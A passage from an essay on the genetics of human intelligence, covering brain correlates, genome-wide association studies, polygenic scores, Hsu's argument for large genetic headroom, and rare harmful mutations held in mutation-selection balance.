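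Cox and colleagues' results partly fit the theory. Frontal and temporal areas were among the strongest correlates of g, but so were the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the surface. Many of these regions improved the prediction of g even after the others were taken into account. As the recombination argument would lead us to expect, a person's intelligence doesn't seem to come from one enlarged part.

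The evidence about individual neurons is much thinner. According to the German medical site DocCheck, Natalia Goriounova and colleagues in Amsterdam examined 35 people who needed surgery for a brain tumour or severe epilepsy. Patients whose neurons were larger and could pass on signals faster tended to have higher IQs. This fits Beren's suspicion that the quality of neural signalling matters more than the number of neurons. But in a sample of 35, an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.08 to 0.65. The patients' tumours or years of seizures could also have affected both their neurons and their test scores.

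Scans can provide indirect evidence from healthy people. Genc (2018) used a type of MRI that estimates how densely neurites, the fibres that carry signals to and from neurons, fill the cortex and how they spread out. Cox and colleagues summarise such work as suggesting that people with sparser, better-organised dendrites, the receiving fibres, may score higher than their grey matter volume predicts. This seems to conflict with the finding about large neurons, which might be expected to have more dendrites. Both could be true if bigger neurons sit further apart, or if an efficient network needs fewer branches. Nobody can yet tell which explanation is right, because the scanner averages over many thousands of cells.

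### Small differences and unmeasured ones

Step 1 is right about brain size. Most healthy adults are within 20% of the average volume, and even the extremes differ by only about a factor of two. The number of cortical neurons probably varies somewhat more, but still only about twofold in samples of up to about a hundred people. These differences are small compared with the thousandfold difference in neuron number between mice and people.

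But differences in brain volume and neuron number explain little of the variation in intelligence. Volume accounts for 6% to 8% of the variance on the best estimates, and neuron number may account for even less. Most of the difference between more and less able people must come from something else, and the obvious candidates are features that researchers can't measure well in living people. *Aging and the human neocortex* puts the number of synapses in the neocortex at about 150 trillion, and the total length of its insulated nerve fibres at 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres in young adults. No scanner can count a living person's synapses, let alone record how strong each one is, how reliably it works or which two cells it joins.

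People who make this argument and people who give the large-effects reply both tend to assume that the physical differences between people's brains are small, and they disagree about what follows. There is hardly any evidence for that assumption when it comes to synapses and wiring. Two brains could have the same volume and the same number of neurons but very different connections between them, just as two computers with identical chips can hold different programs. Some of these differences would also come from education and practice, since learning works largely by changing synapses.

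The damage reply fits these measurements a little better. We would expect weak correlations if, as Alexander suspected, most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without shrinking it. But we would also expect them if most of the gap were learned, so brain measurements can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

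## Thousands of common variants with small effects

Synapses are hard to count, but researchers can read almost all of a person's DNA. Two people differ at about one in a thousand of the three billion letters in the human genome, or a few million letters. People and chimpanzees differ at about one in a hundred. The physicist Stephen Hsu gives these rough figures in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), where he argues that the variants people already carry could, in the right combination, produce someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. If he is right, a human could be far to the right of Einstein on Yudkowsky's line.

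### How an association study works

A genome-wide association study tests millions of variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait. Everyone has two copies of each stretch of DNA, one from each parent, so a person can carry 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given allele. For each variant, the researchers fit a straight line:

score = a + b × (number of copies) + adjustments for age, sex and ancestry.

The slope b is the effect of each additional copy of the allele. If people with 0, 1 and 2 copies have average IQs of 99.7, 100 and 100.3, then b is 0.3 IQ points, or 0.02 SD.

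An allele with frequency p and an effect of b SDs explains 2p(1 − p)b² of the variance. The allele in this example has a frequency of 50%, so it explains 0.02%. An effect this small is hard to tell from chance. A million independent tests at the usual 5% standard would produce about 50,000 false findings, so geneticists accept a variant only if chance would produce a link that strong less than once in 20 million tests. At that standard, a study needs about 150,000 people to have an even chance of detecting this allele.

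A positive result identifies a region of the genome rather than the specific variant responsible. Children inherit DNA in long pieces, so an allele with no effect can show a strong association if it sits near one that affects the trait. Researchers therefore count separate regions, called loci, or the variant with the strongest association in each, called the lead variant.

### What the studies found

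Savage (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals*, combined data from 14 groups who had taken various cognitive tests and found 205 loci associated with intelligence. Some of the associated variants change a protein, and each copy of one of these variants was associated with a difference of 0.01 to 0.08 SD, or 0.15 to 1.2 IQ points. The genes are especially active in the brain. Several regulate the structure and activity of synapses or help neurons develop, which fits the suspicion that intelligence depends more on connections than on brain size. The genes overlap very little with those known to cause intellectual disability.

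Larger samples revealed more variants. Van den Berg and colleagues found 620 lead variants among 490,700 people. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* pools results for six traits related to cognition and reports 3,842 loci.

Studies of educational attainment are bigger still, because people can report their years of schooling on a questionnaire. The largest, *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022), used data from 3 million people and found 3,952 lead variants, compared with 1,271 in a 2018 study of 1.1 million people by Lee and colleagues. For the median variant in the 2022 study, one extra copy of an allele goes with 1.4 more weeks of schooling, and 90% of the effects lie between 0.9 and 3.5 weeks. Even the variants with the largest effects explain only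 about 0.04% of the variance. Schooling isn't the same as intelligence, but Savage estimates that the genetic influences on the two correlate at 0.73.

The studies found thousands of weak associations, as the recombination argument predicts. Studies of this size should have found a few very strong ones instead if some people had a separate brain design that raised intelligence, or a single common "genius gene".

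### Adding the effects up

To calculate a polygenic score, researchers multiply the number of copies a person carries of each variant by that variant's estimated effect, then add the results. Savage's scores explained up to 5.2% of the variance in intelligence. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, followed 10,000 British children and found that a newer score explained almost none of the variance in infancy but 12% by early adulthood. It explained 15% of the variance in a factor that combined test results from different ages. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports 16.4% for the reasoning test in UK Biobank.

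A score that explains 16.4% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.41 with IQ. The 1% of people with the highest scores would then have an average IQ of about 116, and the SD of IQ among people with identical scores would be 13.7, compared with 15 in the whole population. So the score is much more useful for predicting the average IQ of a group than the IQ of one person. Okbay and colleagues likewise warn that their score for education can't usefully predict how far a particular person will go in school, even though 71% of the people in its top tenth in one American sample had finished college, compared with 7% in the bottom tenth.

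In 2014 Hsu predicted that within ten years, researchers would have data from about a million people and could use it to estimate a person's cognitive ability from DNA. His timing was too optimistic. Studies of intelligence still include only half that many people, so his claim that a million would be enough remains untested.

### What remains when siblings are compared

Part of a polygenic score's predictive power can come from a person's home or region rather than from the effects of their own alleles, a weakness shared by heritability estimates from DNA. People also tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which creates correlations between alleles that would otherwise be independent.

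Comparing siblings removes most of this confounding. *Genetics of cognitive performance, education and learning* (Visscher, 2022) describes two genetic lotteries. The first decides who a person's parents are, and the second decides which of the parents' alleles the person inherits. Full siblings had the same result in the first lottery, so genetic differences between them come only from the second. If the sibling with the higher polygenic score tends to do better on tests, the inherited DNA is very probably a cause.

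Okbay and colleagues did this with about 53,000 people who had siblings in the data and 3,500 whose parents were both in it. For education, the effect of the score fell to 56% of its original size, so direct effects accounted for only 31% (0.56 squared) of the variance the score had predicted. For cognitive performance, 82% of the effect remained, and direct effects accounted for 68% of the predicted variance. For height, the figures were 91% and 83%.

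*Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found a much larger drop for IQ, 48%, which would leave only about 27% of the predicted variance. Okbay and colleagues' estimate probably deserves more weight, since its margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Van den Berg and colleagues also found that the effects within families grew as their samples got larger, which we would not expect if the scores mostly reflected upbringing. Common variants therefore cause some of the differences in intelligence between people, though less than the raw predictions suggest.

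### Ten thousand coin tosses

A simple model shows what many small effects add up to. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each has a favourable and an unfavourable allele, both alleles have a frequency of 50%, and every favourable allele adds the same amount. A person has two copies of each variant, so there are 20,000 places where a favourable allele could be. Filling them is like tossing 20,000 coins:

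average = 20,000 × 0.5 = 10,000

SD = √(20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 71.

A person 3 genetic SDs above the mean has about 10,212 favourable alleles, and a person 3 below has about 9,788. They differ by about 424 alleles, about 2% of the 20,000 places.

Their DNA differs in far more than 424 places. They carry different numbers of favourable copies at about 6,250 of the 10,000 variants, almost exactly as many as two people of equal ability do. The abler person has a total of about 3,960 extra favourable copies at some of those variants, and the less able person has about 3,540 at the rest. Most of these differences cancel, leaving the abler person with a net lead of 424 copies.

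A genome with a favourable allele in all 20,000 places would have 10,000 more than average, which is about 141 SDs above the mean (10,000 / 71). Of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived, the luckiest would have had about 10,474 favourable alleles, or about 6.7 SDs above the mean. The chance of getting all 20,000 is about 1 in 10^6,020.

In this model, the human range is tiny compared with what the variants allow. The two people at −3 and +3 are 6 SDs apart, and the best possible genome is 138 SDs above the person at +3. Recombination doesn't prevent such a genome from working, because each allele helps independently of the others. The shared brain design could therefore have enormous unused potential, as Yudkowsky supposed.

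The same numbers can also support the large-effects reply. If the heritability of IQ is 50%, one genetic SD is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points, and each favourable allele adds 0.15 points. The difference of 2% in the number of favourable alleles corresponds to 64 IQ points, the gap between an IQ of 68 and an IQ of 132. All the inherited differences in IQ between people, including those between a struggling pupil and a gifted mathematician, come from small shifts like this one.

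But we can't tell from the number of favourable alleles how much more one person can do than another. If ability were proportional to that number, the person at +3 would be only 4% more able than the person at −3. If each favourable allele instead multiplied ability by 1.005, the person at +3 would be about eight times as able. Association studies can't distinguish these cases, because they measure effects in SDs of a test score. They support the first step of the narrow-range argument, that people differ by small quantities, but they don't settle the third, that the difference in ability is small.

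### Hsu's case for very large headroom

Hsu's calculation is a rougher version of this model. He takes the SD to be about the square root of the number of variants, so 10,000 variants give an SD of 100 alleles and about 100 SDs of possible improvement. His example of extreme ability is the mathematician John von Neumann, who might have been 6 SDs above the mean, which would require only about 600 extra favourable alleles. Hsu thinks some possible genomes would produce people as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond an ordinary person.

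The argument depends on there being many variants and on their effects adding up. Hsu gives several reasons to believe the effects do add up. In the studies he cites, the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77 and those of full siblings raised apart at 0.38. Identical twins share twice as much of the DNA that varies between people as full siblings do, and their IQ correlation is almost exactly twice as high. If intelligence depended on special combinations of alleles, siblings would usually inherit only parts of a combination, and they would resemble each other less than half as much as identical twins do.

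Like Tooby and Cosmides, Hsu bases his argument on how reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. He concludes that people share the same complicated biological mechanisms and differ mostly in simple adjustments to them.

Later evidence mostly supports him on this. Okbay and colleagues looked for dominance, where two copies of an allele don't have exactly twice the effect of one. In 2.6 million people, they found no common variant with a detectable dominance effect on schooling. All such effects together explained about 0.015% of the variance, which was indistinguishable from zero. Deary and colleagues also conclude that non-additive genetic effects contribute little to differences in intelligence.

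Hsu cites selective breeding as evidence that a trait can move very far. For more than 100 generations, researchers have bred one line of maize for high oil content and another for low. The two lines now differ by about 32 times the original SD, and they still have variation left to select. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and probably none has ever laid as many as an ordinary farm hen, which lays almost one a day.

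These examples show that a population's current range is a poor guide to what its alleles can produce. But oil content and egg laying are much simpler to measure than intelligence, and breeders had to keep their plants and animals healthy enough to reproduce at every step. A trait can also reach a limit that counting alleles wouldn't reveal. A hen needs about a day to make an egg, so further selection can't multiply the laying rate by 30 again.

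### How many variants, and how equal?

The estimate of 10,000 variants is uncertain. Hsu got it by comparing the DNA of pairs of people. Pairs differed at about 40 more variants for each additional standard deviation of difference in height or cognitive ability. In his model, 40 is the square root of N × p, where N is the number of variants and p is the frequency of the rarer allele. If p is between 0.1 and 0.2, N is between 8,000 and 16,000.

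But his sample had only a few thousand people, and he estimated the random error at 50 to 100 variants, more than the 40 he was trying to measure. So he treats 10,000 as a rough upper limit, because a much larger number would have produced a clearer signal. The headroom grows with the square root of the number of variants, so it would be half as large if the true number were 2,500.

The assumption of equal effects is certainly wrong. If 10,000 variants contributed equally to the 16% of variance that van den Berg and colleagues attribute to common variants, they should have found about 40 of them. They found 620, so some variants must have much larger effects than others. Unequal effects lower the ceiling, but not by much. If effects follow an exponential distribution, with many small effects and few large ones, the best genome in the coin-toss model is 100 SDs above the mean instead of 141.

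### Why the sum may not go that far

The more serious problem is extrapolation, because the estimates are fine for the people in the study but give absurd totals when they are all added together. If the alleles that Okbay and colleagues linked to longer schooling each have a frequency of around 50%, an average person lacks about 4,000 of them. Taken literally, the estimate of 1.4 weeks per allele means that having all of them would add about 5,500 weeks of school, or more than a century. Counting only direct effects would still leave about 60 years.

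The biologist PZ Myers made a similar complaint about IQ in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016). He mocked the idea of a person with an IQ of about 1,000 because nobody knows what such a number would mean. He is right that the number is meaningless, because IQ only ranks people and no population is large enough to contain someone 60 SDs above its mean. The coin-toss model has the same problem, since its best genome would give someone an IQ of about 1,600. But this doesn't rule out such a person. Hsu could drop the IQ scale and still claim that the person would be far more able than von Neumann.

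More importantly, nobody has measured what an allele does in a person who already has thousands of extra favourable ones. In the coin-toss model, everyone who has ever lived fits within about 950 of the 20,000 possible values, and most people in association studies fit within about 300. The relationship between favourable alleles and intelligence could look linear over such a narrow range and still curve sharply beyond it.

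For example, let z be the number of genetic SDs by which a person is above the mean, and suppose that

ability = z − 0.05 × z².

A person at +3 then has an ability of 2.55 instead of 3, and the curved part of the formula accounts for only 0.5% of the genetic variance. A geneticist would call this trait almost perfectly additive. But ability would peak at 5 SDs above the mean, not Hsu's 100. It would reach that peak at z = 10, and a person at z = 20 would be average. A very large study could detect a curve like this, but the way test makers adjust scores can hide a real curve or create a false one.

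The finding that non-additive effects explain almost none of the variance is much weaker support for Hsu than it seems, because tiny effects that hardly matter for ordinary differences can add up when the whole genome shifts in one direction. For example, dominance explains practically none of the variance in schooling, but Okbay and colleagues estimate that children of first cousins get about one month less of it than other children, because they have two identical copies at more places throughout the genome.

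People who defend the extrapolation can point to the basketball player Shawn Bradley, who is about 7 SDs taller than average. A study of his DNA found that he carries an exceptionally large number of alleles that increase height. This is useful evidence that effects can continue to add up beyond the normal range, but it comes from one person, chosen because he is so tall, and 7 SDs is far short of 100.

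### Overshooting and trade-offs

A commenter on *How to make superbabies*, an essay about genetic enhancement, gave a plausible reason why the relationship might not stay linear. Many alleles may adjust settings in the brain, like the hyperparameters of an AI model. If most people's value for a setting is slightly too low, an association study will correctly find that alleles that raise it are favourable. A few more of these alleles would help, but a person with all of them would probably go past the best value.

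Suppose the average person's setting is 1 unit below the best value, and the harm grows with the square of the distance from it. Raising the setting by 1 unit removes the harm. Raising it by 2 units puts the person 1 unit too high, with the same harm as before. Raising it by 10 units makes the harm 81 times as large, so the study's estimate, which was accurate for a small change, is badly wrong for a large one.

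This objection applies to some alleles more than others. Some may only repair faults, such as a protein that works poorly, and having fewer faults is always better. Others may increase the amount of something useful, such as the energy available to neurons, and these could keep helping somewhat beyond the human range. Hsu's estimate holds only if most of the 10,000 variants are of these two kinds, and association studies don't show which variants are.

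Myers was more concerned about side effects. He compared Hsu to an inexperienced car designer who picks the fastest option for every component without asking what else the component does. He also took Hsu's 10,000 to be a number of genes, about half of those in the human genome, and argued that they must have other functions too. But Hsu was counting variants, and several variants can affect the same gene. Myers's concern is still reasonable, because genes active in neurons are often active elsewhere too.

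The measured side effects, however, are mostly good. In Savage's data, alleles associated with higher intelligence also tend to be associated with a longer life (a genetic correlation of 0.43) and a lower risk of attention deficit disorder (−0.36), depression (−0.27), Alzheimer's disease (−0.27) and schizophrenia (−0.21). Autism is an exception, with a correlation of 0.25. If raising intelligence usually did harm elsewhere, we would expect more exceptions. These correlations don't rule out disadvantages that appear only at extreme values, or that mattered in the past but not now, such as a greater need for food.

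### Why selection left so much variation

If thousands of alleles improve intelligence with few drawbacks, it may seem odd that natural selection hasn't already made them all universal. One explanation is that they do have serious drawbacks, and the alleles that didn't spread to everyone long ago. Another is that selection hasn't had enough time to spread them.

The second answer works surprisingly well for effects this small. Suppose that, for most of human history, people who were 1 SD more intelligent had 5% more surviving children. An allele that raised intelligence by 0.01 SD would give its carriers only 0.05% more surviving children. At that rate, the allele would take about 8,800 generations, or more than 200,000 years, to rise from a frequency of 10% to 90%, and selection would have had to favour it the whole time. So the existence of common alleles that raise intelligence isn't strong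 evidence that they have hidden disadvantages.

Bostrom's remark that humans are the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilization also implies that selection for intelligence was still under way, because people who built a civilization as soon as they were clever enough would have had no time to become cleverer. But farming began independently in many parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Separate populations are unlikely to have all crossed a threshold of intelligence at once, so a stable climate is a better explanation. People may have been clever enough to farm long before then, though the ice age lasted only about 100,000 years, which is short compared with the millions of years over which human brains grew.

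### Markers and causes

Critics also doubt that the variants in these studies cause the differences they are associated with. An allele can improve a polygenic score's predictions because it sits near the true cause, or because parents who carry it raise their children differently. Some people who use these scores to estimate headroom subtract about 18% to correct for the parental effect, which matches Okbay and colleagues' result for cognitive performance. Critics suspect that more than half of the associated variants have no effect of their own.

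Both could be right, because they are about different things. Siblings inherit very long stretches of DNA from each parent, so comparing them can show that something in a stretch affects intelligence, but is even worse than an ordinary association study at showing which variant does. If a score keeps 82% of its effect within families, most of its markers could still have no effect themselves and just be near the variants that do.

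Okbay and colleagues found a sign of this when they used their score in people of African genetic ancestry. It explained only 1.3% and 2.3% of the variance in schooling in two American samples, compared with 12% and 16% among people of European ancestry, whose data they used to build it. Part of the reason is that a marker and a cause that usually occur together in one population may not do so in another. Differences in allele frequencies and in how environments affect people also contribute. A score built from the true causes should predict schooling much better across populations.

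The estimated effects of the variants on the list are also too high on average, because a variant is more likely to pass the strict threshold if chance has exaggerated its effect. Okbay and colleagues corrected for this "winner's curse". Adding up the published effects of a study's 500 strongest alleles without such a correction will overestimate the total.

None of this reduces Hsu's headroom very much by itself. If a marker isn't the cause, a nearby variant is, and that variant also has a better and a worse version. But it means that the size of the headroom is estimated from a model, and that nobody can yet write down the genome that is supposed to reach it.

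### Common alleles or rare ones

Hsu's result also depends heavily on how common the unfavourable alleles are. An average person can improve only by replacing unfavourable alleles, and has few to replace if they are rare. With N variants and an unfavourable allele at frequency q, the best possible genome is √(2Nq / (1 − q)) SDs above the mean. For 10,000 variants:

| Frequency of the unfavourable alleles | Number in an average person | Distance from the average to the best genome |
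|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 141 SDs |
| 10% | 2,000 | 47 SDs |
| 1% | 200 | 14 SDs |
| 0.1% | 20 | 4.5 SDs |

The last row shows what we would expect if the damage reply were entirely right and able people were simply those with few genetic faults. A few people in every million would already have a practically perfect genome, and they would be no further above the mean than many real people are in IQ. In the first row, everyone has thousands of slightly inferior alleles, and even von Neumann would be far closer to the average than to the best possible.

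Hsu's data suggested a case between these rows. Pairs of below-average people differed from each other at more variants than pairs of above-average people did, as we would expect if the rarer allele is usually the harmful one. He put the typical frequency at 10% to 20%, which gives 47 to 71 SDs of headroom in this model. But the signal was weak, and Savage found that variants whose rarer allele has a frequency above 30% contribute more than their share of the heritability.

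Common variants account for roughly half or more of the heritability that DNA studies detect in UK Biobank's reasoning test, so the last row can't be the full explanation. Some of the rest comes from alleles carried by fewer than one person in a hundred, which leave much less room for improvement.

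## Rare harmful mutations and how selection removes them

An allele can stay rare because natural selection keeps removing it while mutation keeps bringing it back. If ordinary differences in intelligence are mostly mutation load, they come from alleles like this, and more intelligent people just carry fewer of them. This is the strictest version of the damage reply, and geneticists can test it, unlike the stories about rocket cars and widget machines.

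### The balance between mutation and selection

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out about a century ago how common a harmful allele should be. Let u be the chance that a working copy of a gene mutates into a harmful one in one generation, and let q be the frequency of harmful copies in the population. Nearly everyone with a harmful copy also has a working copy from the other parent. Compared with people who have two working copies, these carriers have a fraction hs fewer surviving children, where s is the reduction for people with two harmful copies and h is the fraction of that reduction that one copy causes.

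Each generation, mutation raises the frequency by about u and selection lowers it by about hs × q. The frequency settles where the two cancel out:

u = hs × q, so q = u / (hs).

If the mutation rate u is 0.00001 and the reduction in carriers' fitness hs is 0.01, then the allele's equilibrium frequency q is 0.001, or 0.1%. Selection this weak takes a long time to remove an allele. A new mutation that reduces its carriers' number of children by 1% leaves about 100 copies on average, counted over all generations, before it dies out.

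The 0.1% is the total for all harmful versions of the gene. A single letter of DNA mutates about once in 100 million transmissions from parent to child, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the gene implies about a thousand possible harmful changes. Most of these are far rarer than 0.1%, and many occur in only one family.

If one copy does no harm, selection acts only on the few people with two harmful copies, and the frequency settles at √(u/s). With u at 0.00001 and s at 0.01, that is 3.2%. But *Allele frequencies at recessive disease genes are mainly determined by pleiotropic effects* attributes the frequencies of even alleles classed as recessive mainly to their effects on people with one copy. For example, people with two broken copies of the gene KDM5B have an intellectual disability, but people with one broken copy also score below average on reasoning tests. The first formula therefore probably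 applies to most genes.

### A genome with no harmful mutations

Suppose that 5,000 genes affect intelligence and that the numbers above hold for all of them. With two copies of each gene, the average person carries

2 × 5,000 × 0.001 = 10

harmful alleles. When many rare events are independent, the variance of their number is about equal to the mean, so the SD is √10, or 3.2. If every harmful allele lowers intelligence by the same amount, a person with none is 10 / 3.2, or about 3.2 genetic SDs, above the mean.

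At a heritability of 50%, one genetic SD is 10.6 IQ points. Each harmful allele then lowers IQ by 3.4 points, and people without any would have an average IQ of about 134. If people 1 SD more intelligent have 5% more surviving children, as we supposed in the previous section, an allele that lowers IQ by 3.4 points should reduce the number of surviving children its carriers have by 1.1%, which is almost exactly the hs we started with.

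Now suppose selection is a hundred times weaker, with hs at 0.0001. Harmful copies of each gene reach a frequency of 10%, and the average person carries 1,000 harmful copies across all the genes. The mutation-free genome is about 32 SDs (the square root of 1,000) above the mean.

| Harmful alleles in an average person | IQ points lost per allele | Distance from the average to a mutation-free genome | People with a mutation-free genome |
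|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 3.2 SDs | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 10 SDs | practically nobody |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 32 SDs | practically nobody |

In the first row, the most able people are already close to the limit of what the shared design allows, which fits Grace's suggestion that they are better copies of it. In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Beren expected a person without harmful mutations to be far more able than anyone who has ever lived. That requires something more like the second or third row.

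### How the theory reached intelligence research

Psychologists adopted mutation-selection balance to explain why selection has left so much genetic variation in intelligence, even though more intelligent people tend to be healthier and live longer, and people in many cultures find intelligence attractive in a partner.

*Evolutionary and differential psychology* credits Keller and Miller (2006) and Penke and colleagues with applying the theory to cognitive ability. According to *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality*, Penke, Denissen and Miller argued in 2007 that intelligence depends on so many genes that it presents a large target for mutations. The target includes genes that don't currently vary between people but would affect intelligence if they changed. *The evolution of personality disorders* makes a similar case for mental traits in general. Each person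 has about 70 new mutations that neither parent carried, and roughly half of human genes have a role in the nervous system. In 2012, Kevin Mitchell called for researchers to look for mutations that lower intelligence.

The ten-allele example needs only 0.1 new harmful mutations per person per generation (2 × 5,000 × 0.00001), or one in every 700 new mutations, which is plausible. A large target makes it likely that some load exists, but we can't infer from the target's size how much of the variation the load causes.

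### Damaged proteins in UK Biobank

The most direct test is to count people's damaging mutations and compare the counts with their test scores. Most of these studies cover only the exome, the 1% to 2% of the genome that codes for proteins. They count protein-truncating variants, which cut a protein short and usually disable that copy of the gene, and missense variants, which change one building block of the protein and may or may not be harmful.

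One early study, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants*, found no association between these variants and cognitive ability in childhood or late life, but much larger samples did reveal one. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) analysed the exomes of 454,787 people in UK Biobank and counted alleles with a frequency below 1 in 100,000. People with more truncating variants had lower reasoning scores, slower reactions and less schooling. The harm was greatest in genes that rarely have a broken copy in the general population, and that rarity suggests strong selection against damage to them.

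A single variant of this kind can have a large effect. About 1 person in 1,900 in UK Biobank has a broken copy of the gene KDM5B. Carriers who took the reasoning test scored 0.55 SD lower than non-carriers, the equivalent of 8 IQ points. Carriers also had about a year and a half less schooling, whereas a typical common variant changes schooling by 1.4 weeks.

But so few people carry each of these variants that they explain little of the variance. Chen and colleagues found that a polygenic score made from common variants explained 1.3% of the variance in schooling, while having a truncating variant in one of the sensitive genes explained 0.15% and having a damaging missense variant explained 0.05%. The polygenic score was weak because the researchers had to build it without UK Biobank's own data, so a better one would have widened the gap. Results for the reasoning test were similar.

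The figures for general intelligence are no larger. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) calculated g from four tests for about 75,000 people without schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability. Each truncating variant in a sensitive gene lowered g by 0.071 SD, or 1.1 IQ points, and 15.8% of people had at least one. Each damaging missense variant in these genes lowered g by 0.040 SD, or 0.6 points, and 20.5% had at least one.

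If the number per person follows the same distribution as in the ten-allele example, people have an average of 0.17 of these truncating variants and 0.23 of these missense variants. The variance they explain is the average number times the square of the effect:

0.17 × 0.071² + 0.23 × 0.040² ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

Repairing all of them would raise the average person's IQ by only about a third of a point, compared with 34 points for removing all the harmful alleles in the ten-allele example.

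The 0.12% figure is too low for two reasons. First, it was calculated as if all variants of one type were equally harmful. If only one in ten did any harm, but did ten times as much, the average effect would be the same and the variance explained would be ten times as large, or 1.2%. Second, UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than most people, and Fenner and colleagues cite evidence that volunteers with damaging variants are less likely to complete the cognitive tests. Even so, the figure would need a very large correction for these variants to be a major cause of ordinary differences.

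Van den Berg and colleagues searched for individual genes that affect reasoning scores in data from 438,285 people, some of whose scores were estimated from other information about them. They found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants affect the score, and in all 26 the variants lowered it, typically by 0.25 to 1 SD. The associations were largely unchanged when they excluded people with a recorded neurodevelopmental condition. This strongly supports Mitchell's point that it is much easier to spoil a brain than to improve one. But only about 1 person in 200 carries a damaging variant in any of the 26 genes. If the typical loss is half an SD, these variants together explain about 0.1% of the variance in scores.

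### Inbreeding and older fathers

Some harmful alleles do most of their damage when a person has two copies, and inbreeding makes that more likely. The children of first cousins have two identical copies of about a sixteenth of their genome, both inherited from the same great-grandparent. If a harmful allele has a frequency of 0.1%, a child of unrelated parents has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of inheriting it twice. For a child of first cousins the chance is about 1 in 16,000, or 63 times as high.

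In *Directional dominance on stature and cognition in diverse human populations* (2015), Joshi, Esko and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the DNA inherited from each parent was identical in 354,224 people from 102 research samples. People with more identical stretches were, on average, shorter, had lower g and had spent less time in education. For children of first cousins, the difference in education was equivalent to 10 months of schooling. Related parents may also differ from others in income or religion, but the effects were similar on different continents, so one local custom is unlikely to explain them.

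Ten months is far more than the one month that Okbay and colleagues estimated from common variants. Much of the difference could come from rare variants, as we would expect if selection keeps harmful recessive alleles rare. Inbreeding studies are therefore good evidence that people carry a hidden load of such alleles that affects intelligence. But they provide little evidence about ordinary variation, because few people in most of these samples have closely related parents.

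Older fathers offer another test, because sperm cells accumulate mutations as men age. *The Effect of Paternal Age* studied families of twins in Minnesota and controlled for the parents' own IQ, because more intelligent people tend to have children later. Children of older fathers had slightly higher IQs before this correction, but afterward the association was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

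This result is hardly evidence against the theory, because the expected effect is tiny. A father who is 20 years older passes on about 30 extra mutations. In the ten-allele example, one new mutation in 700 is harmful and lowers IQ by 3.4 points, so the older father's child would score an average of 0.15 points lower. Any study of ordinary size would miss that, and a small difference between men who become fathers early and those who do so late could easily hide it.

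### Rare variants across the whole genome

Exome studies leave out nearly all of the genome, including the DNA that controls when and where genes are active. Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*, tried to capture the effects of the whole genome by studying relatives, who share rare variants as well as common ones. In their sample of about 20,000 people in Scotland, common variants accounted for 23% of the variance in g, and whatever else relatives inherit together accounted for another 31%. Together these give the 54% heritability estimate that Deary and colleagues cite.

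That 31% may include some effects of upbringing. Hill and colleagues allowed for similarity within couples, sibling groups and nuclear families, but cousins can also go to the same school. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* objects that estimates based on kinship contain an unknown amount of environmental influence. Deary and colleagues add that the method can't separate the effects of people's own alleles from the effects of the home their parents' alleles helped to create.

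Hill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 7,019 unrelated people, inferring rarer variants from a reference collection of genomes. Variants with a frequency of 0.1% to 1% explained 23% of the variance in g, nearly half of the total heritability of 50%. If this is right, rare alleles matter about as much as common ones. But the error range is 4% to 41%, so the true share could be quite small.

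Wainschtein and colleagues had far more data and read the rare variants directly. Across 34 traits, variants with a frequency of 0.01% to 1% accounted for an average of 22% of the heritability they found in DNA. Schooling had the highest share, 43%. For the reasoning test, the share was 25%, according to *Is missing heritability actually missing?*, an essay on the theory of rare variants. The test's total heritability was 33%, so rare variants explain about 8% of the variance in scores. Dividing by the test's reliability of 0.6, as in the first section, gives about 14% for an error-free test.

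If selection had not affected these variants, we would expect the genetic variance to be spread evenly over all frequencies of the rarer allele, from 0% to 50%. Variants below 1% would then account for only 2% of the heritability, rather than a quarter. Hill and colleagues made the same comparison and also found that intelligence departs from this neutral pattern. Selection has therefore probably kept many of the alleles that affect intelligence rare.

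The essay predicts how much of heritability rare variants should explain. A rare variant's contribution to the variance grows with its frequency q and the square of its effect b, according to the formula in the previous section. Stronger selection makes q smaller, but alleles under strong selection also tend to have larger effects. If the strength of selection is proportional to b², the lower frequency offsets the larger effect, and variants under strong and moderate selection contribute about equally. The essay uses published estimates of the strength of selection to conclude that alleles with a frequency below 0.5% should account for 9% to 25% of heritability, with brain-related traits near the bottom of that range. It attributes the higher shares for intelligence and schooling to environmental influences that are counted as genetic in whole-genome studies. That is a reasonable suspicion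 about the 43% for schooling, but the 25% for reasoning needs less explaining because it is close to the essay's central prediction of 22.6% for variants below 1%.

Variants with a frequency below 0.01% could add to heritability, since the main whole-genome analysis left them out. When Wainschtein and colleagues included them, the average estimate changed by only about 6% in either direction, but the method gave impossible negative values for many traits. The largest change was for number of children, whose heritability rose from 7% to 13%. This fits the theory, because number of children is the closest measure of fitness in the data, and selection should keep alleles that reduce it the rarest.

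### Other reasons for the variation to persist

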